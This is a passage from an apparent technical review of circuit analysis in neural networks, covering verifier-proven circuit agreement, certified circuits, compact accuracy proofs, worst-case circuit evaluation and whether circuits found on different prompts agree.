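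Pooling works only if the same features recur across prompts, and sometimes they don't. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. They therefore group similar features by hand. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automate the grouping, using single neurons as the features. They measure how similar two features are in the input words that activate them and the outputs they promote, then average this similarity over the prompts where both appear. If two features never appear together, they set the similarity to zero, even if the features do the same job on different prompts. The clustering step can still join such features through a third that resembles both.

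In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues drew graphs for 100 prompts for each of four concepts: toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. The graphs explain a probe's score instead of the model's next word. A probe is a simple classifier that detects the concept in the model's activations. They conclude that the graphs share a core but differ outside it, because the features that best predict the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

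This is weaker evidence for a common circuit than it sounds. A feature that appears on only one prompt can't help predict the scores on the others, so choosing predictive features already favors common ones. Random features are also a weak comparison, since most features are absent from most graphs. One of the two most important toxicity features appeared on only about half of the prompts. The most informative sentiment feature appeared on 87 of 100, but it was almost equally active on positive and negative prompts, so it probably detects the type of text. The result shows that some features recur, but the graphs as a whole could still differ greatly.

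### Whether fixed connections make a global circuit

A list of virtual weights contains only possible influences, so it isn't enough to show that a circuit is global. The weights 2, 3 and −1 show how strongly A, B and C can affect T, but not when A, B and C are active or whether the output would stay the same without them.

The full replacement model produces an output for every input, but it often disagrees with the original model. Adding error nodes fixes the disagreement only for one prompt. Neither version is a global circuit, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs are only "locally valid".

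Better training might reduce the disagreement on ordinary text, but a transcoder learns from a sample of inputs, which can leave out rare cases. In the earlier network with a rare trigger, the neuron t is active on only two of about a million inputs. A random sample of 10,000 inputs would probably include neither of them, so a transcoder trained on that sample could omit t without increasing its training error.

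Fixed connections can describe a mechanism that applies to more than one prompt. Researchers can use the link from the "6 + 9" feature to numbers ending in 5 to predict what should happen in 26 + 39 or 76 + 19, and they can test that prediction by suppressing the feature. A circuit that matches the network on every input may not explain the mechanism, since the whole network also meets that condition.

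In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) studied small transformers without MLP blocks on tasks such as finding an earlier word and copying the one after it. They describe the weights with a small set of coordinates, each of which stands for an elementary operation in a particular component. These coordinates are enough to detect which circuits a trained model has learned.

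The form of the features can also imply facts about many inputs at once. Suppose a feature adds one contribution from each of two numbers, with the attention pattern held fixed, and is active when the sum is positive. Such a feature cannot respond to every pair that adds up to 5 and to no others. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the contributions for each pair have a positive sum. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so their combined total is also positive, and the feature must be active for at least one of them. Detecting a sum of 5 therefore takes more than one step, which explains why Ameisen and colleagues found intermediate features for particular pairs of digits.

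## Circuits with proofs of agreement

The searches described so far test a circuit on a finite number of inputs. A neural network verifier is a program that can cover infinitely many at once. It takes a network, a range for each input variable and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that the condition holds for every input within those ranges. Hadad and colleagues used a verifier to find circuits whose outputs provably stay close to the network's in a neighbourhood of given images.

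### How a verifier works

Take a network with one input x:

- h₁ = relu(x)
- h₂ = relu(x − 0.9)
- output = h₁ + h₂

Under zero ablation, the circuit {h₁} outputs relu(x). It agrees with the network exactly at x = 0. We want to know whether its output stays within 0.2 of the network's for every x from −1 to 1.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the lowest and highest value of each neuron. Here h₁ is between 0 and 1 and h₂ is between 0 and 0.1, so the network's output is between 0 and 1.1 and the circuit's is between 0 and 1. From these ranges, the method can only conclude that the difference between the outputs is between −1 and 1.1. This range is too wide to be useful because the calculation allows x to be 1 in the network and 0 in the circuit at the same time.

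A better method bounds each neuron by straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, relu(x) lies between x/2 and (x + 1)/2. The network and the circuit share the same x, so the x terms cancel in the difference between the lines, and the two copies of h₁ can differ by at most 0.5. This narrows the bounds on the total difference to −0.5 and 0.6, which are still too loose.

The verifier then splits the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, both copies of h₁ equal x and cancel. If x is below 0, both are 0. Either way, the difference comes only from h₂ and is between 0 and 0.1, so the circuit passes. With a tolerance of 0.05, the circuit would fail, and the verifier could return x = 1 as a counterexample.

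Only neurons that can switch between on and off within the range need to be split into cases, but k such neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ cases. In a narrow range most neurons stay on or stay off, so a proof may be feasible near a given image even though checking a circuit on every input is coNP-complete. Hadad and colleagues used the verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines adjustable straight-line bounds with case splitting. It can run out of time and return "unknown".

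### Two tests and a doubled network

A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within δ of the network's output for every input in a region. Here, the region is all images in which each pixel differs by at most ε from the same pixel in one of a few given images. The parts of the network outside the circuit have fixed values, such as zero.

Verifiers usually check one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues combine the whole network and the circuit into a doubled network. Both halves receive the same input, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs, as in the example above.

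A circuit is patching-robust if its output on a given image x stays within δ of the network's, no matter which nearby image z supplies the values of the missing parts. In the doubled network, the full network now runs on z and passes those values to the circuit, which runs on x. The verifier keeps x fixed and varies z over the region. Hadad and colleagues use three linked copies to vary the circuit's input and the replacement values at the same time.

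The search is the greedy one described earlier, starting at the output and working backwards. It removes a part only if the verifier proves that the smaller circuit still passes, so it needs one proof attempt per part.

### Results for neighbourhoods of images

Hadad and colleagues tested the method on four small image networks. One classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, one classifies photographs into the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and one classifies German traffic signs from GTSRB. The fourth, TaxiNet, steers a taxiing aircraft from runway images, so it outputs a number instead of a class. Each circuit had to work on inputs near three images, and there were at least 100 circuits per dataset.

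For comparison, they ran the same greedy search without a verifier, testing each circuit only on the three images themselves. Afterwards the verifier checked whether these circuits were input-robust:

| Network | Average size, tested on images | Share that is input-robust | Average size, verified | Time, tested on images | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
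| CIFAR-10, 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB, 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet, 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

(Hadad and colleagues give the size of the digit network as 31 neurons, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34, which is also the number behind their percentages.)

All the verified circuits are input-robust because the search never accepts a removal without a proof. This guarantee requires few extra parts. On MNIST, the average verified circuit includes about four neurons that the unverified circuit lacks, and omits about one that the unverified circuit has.

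The low scores of the unverified circuits are not very surprising, because a greedy search keeps removing parts as long as the difference stays below δ, and so tends to stop when the difference is just under it. If a circuit differs from the network by 1.95 on an image and the tolerance is 2, a slight change to the image may push the difference above 2. Searching with a stricter tolerance, or on slightly altered images, might make many more of the circuits robust. The verifier would then have to check each circuit only once, at the end of the search, instead of checking every removal.

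If an unverified circuit is strictly within the tolerance on an image, it stays within it under small enough changes to the image, because the outputs of these networks change continuously. Hadad and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that even infinitesimal changes break the unverified circuits. On TaxiNet, 62.2% of the unverified circuits were robust when each pixel could change by 0.001, compared with 9.5% at 0.005.

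### What "agreement" means in these experiments

In the three classification networks, the main test measures only the score of the correct class. An MNIST circuit passes if this score stays within 2.0 of the network's, regardless of the other nine digits' scores. A circuit proven robust can therefore give a different answer from the network.

Other tests on the same digit images gave very different circuit sizes. Verified circuits had 12.0 neurons on average when the correct digit had to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up, and 28.1 neurons, most of the network, when all ten scores had to stay within 4.0 of the full network's.

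Circuits can also be too large because the verifier ran out of time. When Hadad and colleagues allowed each pixel of a digit to change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average size rose from 15.8 to 28.8 neurons. But removing the output neurons of the nine other digits can't change the correct digit's score, so no circuit needs more than 25 of the 34 neurons to pass this test. The search must have kept some neurons only because the verifier couldn't complete a proof. The search took about 50 seconds per neuron, which fits this explanation because the limit for case splitting was 45 seconds.

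These proofs also cover only a tiny part of the input space. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the region around one digit image makes up at most about 10⁻¹³³² of all possible images and excludes nearly every other handwritten digit. Two people's sevens differ by far more than 0.01 in many pixels, so a proof for one doesn't cover the other.

A verifier could in principle cover every image for a network as small as the digit network, which has 13 neurons in the first hidden layer and 11 in the second. The network and the circuit compute the same sums in the first layer, so together they have at most 13 + 11 + 11 = 35 neurons to split into on and off cases. That gives up to 2³⁵, or about 34 billion, combinations. Within each combination, both outputs are linear functions of the image, so linear programming can find the largest difference between them. This takes a lot of computation, but far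 less than testing even the 2⁷⁸⁴ black-and-white images one by one. The verifier might still find that no small circuit passes.

### Results for replacement values

For patching robustness, Hadad and colleagues compared verified circuits with circuits from searches that used zero or mean ablation:

| Network | Zero ablation: size, share robust | Mean ablation: size, share robust | Verified: size | Time, verified |
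|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20.0, 58.0% | 19.2, 55.7% | 17.0 | 715 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1, 46.4% | 64.1, 33.3% | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| GTSRB | 32.6, 38.0% | 33.4, 40.5% | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8, 57.1% | 5.4, 63.3% | 5.4 | 176 s |

(The shares leave out circuits for which the check timed out, which was 31% of cases on CIFAR-10.)

On MNIST, the verified circuits are smaller than the others despite their stronger guarantee. This is possible because the replacement values come from images close to the original. A neuron with the value 5 on the original image might range from 4.9 to 5.1 on nearby images. Setting it to 0 might ruin the output, but replacing it with a value from that range would hardly affect the output, so the circuit can leave the neuron out.

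The test therefore becomes easier to pass as the region shrinks. If the region contains only the original image, every replacement equals the original value, and the empty circuit passes. On MNIST, verified circuits averaged 11.3 neurons when pixels could change by 0.005, 17.0 at 0.01 and 23.2 at 0.05. A small patching-robust circuit may show only that most neurons barely change near this image. Finding out which neurons matter for telling a 7 from a 1 would require replacement values from images of a 1.

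### Proofs that a circuit is small

Hadad and colleagues' claims about minimality rely on the two conditions that make the combined test monotone: the region that supplies the replacements must contain the input region, and the values that neurons take on different inputs must combine freely. Their proofs of agreement don't rely on these conditions.

The MNIST experiment meets the first condition, since pixels could change by 0.01 for the circuit's input and by 0.012 for the replacements. It almost certainly doesn't meet the second condition, because the network has two hidden layers and the second layer depends on the first.

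One way to make the test monotone is to let each missing part vary independently over the whole range that interval arithmetic gives for it, since a restored part always computes a value within that range. But these ranges become very wide in deep networks, so the search may be unable to remove many parts.

To prove that no smaller circuit exists, Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets, the sets of parts whose removal makes the whole network fail.

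Suppose parts a, b and c all have the value 1 on the given input, the output is step(2a + b + c − 2.5), and missing parts are zero. The search goes as follows:

1. Remove one part at a time. Without a, the sum is −0.5 and the output is wrong, so {a} is a blocking set. Without b or without c, the sum is 0.5 and the output is right.
2. Choose the fewest parts that include at least one from every known blocking set. This is called a minimum hitting set, and here it is {a}. Tested as a circuit, {a} gives −0.5 and fails.
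3. Remove pairs of parts, skipping those that contain a. Without b and c, the sum is −0.5, so {b, c} is also a blocking set.
4. The minimum hitting set now has two parts, for example {a, b}. This circuit gives 0.5 and passes, so it is a minimum circuit.

At every stage, the size of the hitting set is a lower bound on the size of the smallest passing circuit. The relationship between circuits and blocking sets also holds in reverse. In this example, the passing circuits are {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, b, c}. The smallest set that includes a part from each is {a}, which is also the smallest blocking set.

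Without monotonicity, the lower bound can be wrong. In the earlier network with the output relu(x) − relu(x) + x, the method would give a lower bound of three parts, although the third part alone passes.

Timeouts can cause the same kind of error. The greedy search can safely treat "unknown" as a failure, because at worst it keeps an unnecessary part. The search for blocking sets has to treat it as a pass, because wrongly recording a set as blocking could make the lower bound too high.

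Hadad and colleagues tried this on 50 digit images, with sets of up to three neurons. A network of 34 neurons has 6,579 such sets, and each may need its own proof attempt. They never found a circuit smaller than the bound. This only weakly supports the bounds, because a greedy search can easily miss the smallest circuit.

### How far verifiers reach in 2026

An annual competition compares verifiers on shared problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN won again. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, was a close second.

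The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because some problems for this network allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, and the team that proposed them replaced one of the usual components to make proofs easier. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe is a language model. The closest is a pair of classifiers, with about 4,000 parameters each, that sort sentences after another model has turned them into lists of numbers.

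One benchmark requires proofs over a whole input space. Its networks certify the safety of control systems, and the property to be proved must hold in every state within given limits. The networks have only two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters.

Even ordinary robustness proofs can take a long time. For a wide image network trained to make such proofs easier, α,β-CROWN still timed out on 14% of 10,000 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each. Proofs about circuits are harder because the verifier has to handle a doubled or tripled network.

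The competition's new file format lets a property refer to several networks at once, which should make it easier to state that a circuit agrees with its network, though it doesn't make the proof easier.

These proofs also depend on the verifier having no bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted the results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and found one from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition. A long-term goal of the competition is for verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

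### Guarantees about the discovery dataset

A different kind of guarantee concerns the examples from which researchers find a circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, want the circuit to stay the same if somebody adds, deletes or replaces a few of them. Their method works with any search algorithm:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability p, and run the search on what is left.
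2. Repeat this many times, and record how often the search includes each part.
3. Keep the parts that appear in more than a share τ of the runs. Classify parts that are absent from more than a share τ as certainly out, and leave the rest undecided. The final circuit contains only the first group.

For image networks, they used p = 0.6, τ = 0.95 and 1,000 runs. The decisions then hold for up to r changes to the dataset, where r is the whole-number part of

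log(1.5 − τ) / log p

With these settings the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change.

If somebody changes r examples, a run deletes all of them with probability pʳ, in which case the change does not affect it. The share of runs that include a given part can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. If the share started above τ and pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ, it stays above one half. Covering more changes requires deleting much more data. With τ = 0.95, five changes require a deletion probability p of about 0.89.

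The method guarantees that a part classified as "in" still wins a majority vote after the change. *Certified Circuits* states a stronger theorem, that the part keeps its "in" classification, but the part may in fact become undecided. Suppose the search includes a part in every run, and somebody adds one example that makes the search drop the part whenever that example is present. With p = 0.6, a run deletes the new example 60% of the time, so the part now appears in 60% of runs. That is a majority but far below the 95% required, so the part disappears from the certified circuit.

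Stability also does not imply agreement with the network. A search algorithm that always returned the same ten neurons, regardless of its data, would be perfectly stable even if those neurons did nothing useful.

Anani and colleagues looked for one circuit per image class and measured how often it recognized images of that class. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the certified circuits in one network were right 95% of the time using 34% of the network's channels. Ordinary circuits were right 83% of the time using 70% of the channels, and the full network was right 78% of the time.

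A circuit that is more accurate than the network does not reproduce the network's behavior. With accuracies of 95% for the circuit and 78% for the network, the two must give different answers on at least 17% of the images. On a set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full network 7%, so they disagreed on at least 87%. The high scores may partly reflect a bias toward the class each circuit was made for. A circuit for crocodiles that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%, because its test contains only crocodiles.

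The results for GPT-2 small are easier to interpret because the full model was right on every prompt in the main tests. On name completion, the certified circuit was also always right with 12.9% of the edges, while the ordinary circuit needed 30%. On completing the year in which a war ended, the certified circuit needed 1% of the edges and the ordinary one needed 4%.

This method can handle much larger models than a verifier, because it only has to run the search repeatedly. Anani and colleagues reused calculations to keep the total time to about 2.4 times that of a single search.

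### Guarantees about accuracy on every input

A verifier proves agreement near a few inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead proves how accurate a model is over all its possible inputs. The models are transformers with one layer and one attention head, trained to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest, so there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

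Running the model on every input proves its exact accuracy. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs that use an explanation of how the model works. They found that the model's attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copies the number with the most weight.

The first shortcut relies on attention being a weighted average. If the model is right on certain simple sequences, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it must also be right on sequences that mix them. The proof therefore only has to check the simple sequences. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation and replace parts of the calculation with approximations. These are the average results for 151 models:

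| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check simple sequences | about 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Best of the shorter proofs | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and its accuracy bound is less than five percentage points lower. Since the correct answer is always the largest number, the proof also shows that the model agrees with the rule "output the largest number" on at least 95% of all inputs. It doesn't establish what the model does on the remaining inputs, roughly 790,000 of them, so it can't rule out a rare trigger.

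Gross and colleagues use the term pessimal ablation for replacing whatever the explanation leaves out with the values that would hurt the model's performance most. This gives a lower bound on performance that holds for all the values the left-out parts could take, whereas zero, mean and resample ablation show how a circuit performs with particular replacements.

The bound can be far too pessimistic if the proof bounds related quantities separately. Suppose a score is the sum of 10y and −10y + z, where y is 0 or 1 and z is between −0.1 and 0.1. The score is just z, so it can't fall below −0.1. But adding the lowest values of the two terms, 0 and −10.1, gives a bound of −10.1. Moving −10y, the predictable part of the second term, into the first term cancels the 10y and fixes the problem. This kind of rearrangement raised the proved accuracy in the third row of the table from 34.9% to 70.2%.

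Sometimes no such trick is available. The main component of the matrix that determines attention is about 620 times as large as the next, so it approximates the matrix very well on its own. But this matrix is a product of several others. When Gross and colleagues approximated each factor separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy bound became useless.

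Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in real networks. This would be a serious obstacle in deeper models. If each of ten layers could triple an error, the worst-case error would be 3¹⁰ (about 59,000) times the original, even if the errors mostly cancel in practice. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case bounds with estimates of typical behaviour, but these would no longer rule out rare failures.

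*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade explanations found by any other method, since a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. It cites two later papers that continue this work, including one by Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jason Gross and others on networks that learn the operations of mathematical groups. Researchers had already proposed conflicting explanations of how these networks work, so the networks are a good test of whether proofs can settle such disagreements.

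## Whether circuits found on different inputs agree

A circuit that matches its network on average may still fail on some prompts, and a different set of prompts may lead to a different circuit. Researchers have found both problems in well-known circuits. They disagree about whether two different circuits for the same task mean that the network solves the task in two ways.

### Published circuits on their worst inputs

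*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compared each of three published circuits with its model on a million pairs of prompts to find the inputs on which the circuit does worst. Two of the circuits come from GPT-2 small, where one completes names and the other completes years. The third comes from a small transformer without MLP blocks and completes the documentation of Python functions by naming the next parameter to describe.

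Each pair has a clean prompt and a replacement prompt, which supplies the values of the missing parts. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew 1,000 of each and tried every combination. They also repeated the test with more closely matched pairs, in which, for example, the place and the object in a name prompt stay the same. The table gives the KL divergence between model and circuit:

| Circuit | Any pair: average | Any pair: worst | Matched pairs: average | Matched pairs: worst |
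|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Years | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

If a model is almost certain of its answer, a divergence of 5.15 means that the circuit gives that answer a probability of about 0.6%. With arbitrary pairs, the name circuit therefore does badly on typical inputs, not just rare ones. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this test by pointing out that the published explanation of the circuit involves only names, so the place and the object shouldn't matter. That is a fair objection to the explanation, but researchers found the circuit with matched pairs, and those are a better guide to its rare failures.

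Some of the failures with matched pairs are serious. In one prompt, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and the text ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". GPT-2 correctly predicts "Stephen". The circuit predicts "Jacob", and assigns it nearly 700 times the probability of its next most likely prediction.

The year circuit did much better. Its top answer matched the model's even on its ten worst arbitrary pairs. These pairs combine a late year, such as 1694, with an early one, such as 1601. Few two-digit endings can follow 94, while almost all can follow 01, so the replacement values move the predictions far from the right ones.

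The name circuit did especially badly on sentences about a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. However, four of the circuit's ten worst arbitrary pairs are about a basketball. In all ten, the right answer is a woman's name and the replacement prompt contains only men's names. The parts outside the circuit may therefore carry information about gender, whether or not they also respond to romance.

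They also worked out how many inputs such a test needs. Suppose we want an upper limit on the 99th percentile of the divergence, the value that only 1% of inputs exceed. The 99th percentile of a random sample will often be too low, so they use a slightly higher one. For a percentile p and a safety margin ε, they sort n independent draws and take the m-th smallest, where m is (p + ε)n rounded up. This value is too low only if at least m draws fall below the true percentile. Each draw does so with probability p, so

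Pr(the limit holds) = Pr(Binomial(n, p) ≤ m − 1)

With p = 0.99 and ε = 0.005, 1,049 draws give 95% confidence. Using the largest draw as the limit gives the same confidence with only 299 draws, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05, but that limit is looser. The million pairs in the experiment reuse the same prompts, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso count them as only 1,000 independent draws, which give about 93% confidence.

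A limit on the 99th percentile does not constrain the remaining 1% of inputs, which could include a rare trigger. It also applies only to prompts from the same source, and the name prompts mention only eight objects.

### Why scores on one input can mislead

The choice of score affects which inputs look worst. If the network's preference for the right answer, Q_M, is close to zero, the relative error can be very large even when the circuit's preference, Q_C, differs only slightly from it. This helps explain why the error on one sentence from Wu and colleagues rose from 0.267 with 31 edges to about 80 in a larger circuit.

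Wu and colleagues found that prompts with a small Q_M tend to have large relative errors, while the absolute difference between circuit and network tends to be larger when Q_M is large. They explain this by what they call selective contribution scaling. When a prompt makes the network prefer the right answer more strongly, the most important edges contribute much more, but the minor ones contribute about the same as before. Suppose a circuit keeps one main edge and leaves out many minor ones:

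| Prompt | Main edge | Minor edges together | Q_M | Q_C | Difference | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference | 10 | −0.9 | 9.1 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weak preference | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 9 |

The circuit leaves out the same contribution on both prompts, but the relative error is 90 times as large on the second.

To make single-prompt scores less erratic, Wu and colleagues suggest using the largest error at the chosen circuit size or any larger size. The 31-edge circuit would then score about 80 instead of 0.267. This prevents a chance match from looking like success but doesn't solve the problem of small denominators. Wu and Barez introduced a different score for single prompts, normalized deviation faithfulness, which they describe as robust.

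Wu and colleagues conclude that the variation between prompts is largely benign. That is convincing for extreme relative errors, but it doesn't explain the sentence about Stephen and Jacob, where the network clearly favored the right name but the circuit confidently predicted the wrong one.

### Different prompts, different circuits

In the name prompts of the worst-input test, the recipient always came first, as in "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) varied this order in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They wrote 100 prompts for each combination of two name orders and 15 wordings, 3,000 in total. They then traced a separate circuit for every prompt that the model completed correctly.

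The ACC++ method starts from the components that directly affect the score of the right name and works backwards. When an attention head moves information from one word to another, the method looks for the signals that made the head attend to that word. A signal is what an earlier component writes in one particular direction that the head reads. The method removes the strongest signals until the head's attention to that word falls below a threshold, and the removed signals become edges of the circuit. This takes a single run of the model and no replacement prompts.

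In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, one for each order of names. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, the circuits grouped by wording instead. In Gemma-2 2B, neither grouping was clear, and circuits for the same template were hardly more alike than circuits for any two prompts. The first version of the paper concluded that none of the three models has a single circuit for this task. The revised version describes the circuits as sensitive to the structure of the prompt.

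The groups were less distinct when Franco and colleagues compared only components or edges and ignored the signals on them. In GPT-2 small, for example, head 9 in layer 9 copies the recipient's name in both orders but receives very different signals. When the recipient comes second, earlier heads mark that name as the second item of a pair. They can't do this when the recipient comes first, so head 9 uses more general cues, such as one part of the sentence mirroring another. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive.

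They also tested a multilingual model on prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits grouped first by the order of names and then by language, so changing the order of names within one language made more difference than translating the prompt. The Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed the most.

Wu and colleagues found an even sharper split in GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement, where the model continues phrases like "The book on the table" with a singular verb. They used their scoring method, CEAP, to find a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written in several templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. Noise in the search can't easily explain this, because it would also have made circuits within each group differ. Circuits also varied by template in Pythia-160M and on the name and year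 tasks.

They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be "an unattainable goal", because people can phrase the same task in endless ways. But this doesn't require endless circuits, and in GPT-2 small the 30 name templates gave only two main groups. The size of the combined circuit depends on whether new templates keep adding important edges, and nobody has measured how quickly the total grows. It can't exceed the number of edges in the whole network, but the combined circuit might still become too large to be useful.

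Someone who changes a circuit to control a model's behaviour can't be sure what will happen on an unfamiliar template. For example, Wu and colleagues patched a circuit from one prompt to make the model favour plural verbs on another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

They hoped that weight-sparse models might use one circuit for all templates. Among models that differed only in sparsity, those with fewer non-zero weights had more overlap between circuits for different templates. But the overlap between circuits for different tasks also rose, by a comparable amount in one case. The sparser models may use each part for more purposes, so the experiment doesn't show that these models merged the circuits for different templates of one task.

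Wu and colleagues suggest redefining a task as a collection of prompts that engage the same circuit. Every task would then have a single circuit by definition. But which prompts belong together would depend on the search method and its limit on circuit size.

### When different circuits do the same job

A lack of overlap between circuits is compatible with two very different situations. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons that both copy a binary input x, and its output is step(h₁ + h₂). Another network has a second binary input t, which indicates the template:

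- h₁ = relu(x + t − 1)
- h₂ = relu(x − t)
- output = step(h₁ + h₂)

Both networks output x. In the network with the template input, h₁ copies x when t is 1, and h₂ copies it when t is 0. Under zero ablation, each network has one circuit that uses only h₁ and another that uses only h₂. In the network with two copies, either circuit works on every input. In the network with the template input, the h₁ circuit always outputs 0 when t is 0, so it is wrong on those inputs if x is 1. Running each circuit on the inputs used to find the other distinguishes the two networks, but comparing the circuits' neurons does not.

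Bayat Makou and colleagues ran this kind of transfer test on 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of words, the same copying task as in their comparison of ACDC with EAP-IG. The prompts all had the same form, but the words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a mixture of all four. The bands contained lower-case words of similar lengths. For each model and each of these five conditions, they drew three separate datasets and used ACDC to find a circuit for each dataset.

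They measured overlap as the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them:

| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
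| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits found for different conditions look quite different, but so do circuits found using two datasets for the same condition. On average, each circuit works almost as well on the other conditions as on its own. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between how the circuits look and how they perform "phantom specialization".

Most of the performance comes from edges that appear in the circuits for at least three of the five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges that appear in all five circuits keep only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges that appear in three or four circuits recovers at least 99% of the remaining difference in every model above 70M parameters.

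Bayat Makou and colleagues also report that edges found in only one condition help the other conditions 81–97% as much as their own. But in every model, the reported gain equals the difference in accuracy between the fully shared edges and the complete circuit. The test therefore seems to have included every edge in the circuit that wasn't fully shared, including many that several conditions share. If so, it is another measure of how well complete circuits transfer, and it doesn't show what the unique edges do.

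### How similar the transferred circuits are

The averages combine two directions of transfer with very different results. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92% of prompts right on the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands got only 72% right on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the circuits for rare words being larger and containing most of the edges in the circuits for common words. That is plausible, but it also means that the smaller circuits lack something that helps with rare words.

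Circuits with similar accuracy can also succeed on different prompts. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of prompts. That is close to what we would expect if their errors were unrelated. In that case, two circuits with 88% and 86% accuracy would agree about 77% of the time, and two with 96% and 95% accuracy would agree about 91% of the time.

Another test copied the model's internal state at the last word from one band's run into another's. In the four larger models, the output then followed the copied state at least 94% of the time. But the copying worked best in late layers, where the state may already contain the answer. The test therefore shows that the models represent the answer compatibly across bands, but it gives little evidence about how they found it.

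To check that their transfer tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt means either "copy the word that followed this one earlier" or "ignore the prompt and use a memorized table". Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads damaged only the copying, and removing MLP blocks damaged only the table lookup.

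In these six models, circuits for the two different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 between circuits for the same rule. On the other rule's prompts, a circuit ranked the right answer above its own rule's answer only 58% of the time, where chance is 50%. The tests can therefore detect two clearly separate mechanisms. The experiment didn't include mechanisms that share most of their parts, which would be harder to tell apart.

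The tests could also miss small effects. The smallest advantage on a circuit's own condition that they had an 80% chance of detecting ranged from 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The measured advantages were 1.6 to 2.9 points and were statistically significant in all five models.

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute these advantages to resample ablation, because they disappear under zero ablation. But in the three largest models, the circuits barely work under zero ablation, so there is almost no performance to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantages in these models are larger, at about 5 to 7 points, though not statistically significant. A small amount of real specialization remains possible.

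The main result also held for another 75 circuits on subject–verb agreement. The advantage on a circuit's own frequency band was between 0.2 and 1.9 percentage points, and was statistically significant only in Pythia-410M. The edges present in at least three of the five conditions were again enough to preserve nearly all of the accuracy. But circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models transfer was better from common to rare words than from rare to common. The opposite pattern in the copying task is therefore not a general effect of word frequency.

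### The missing transfer test

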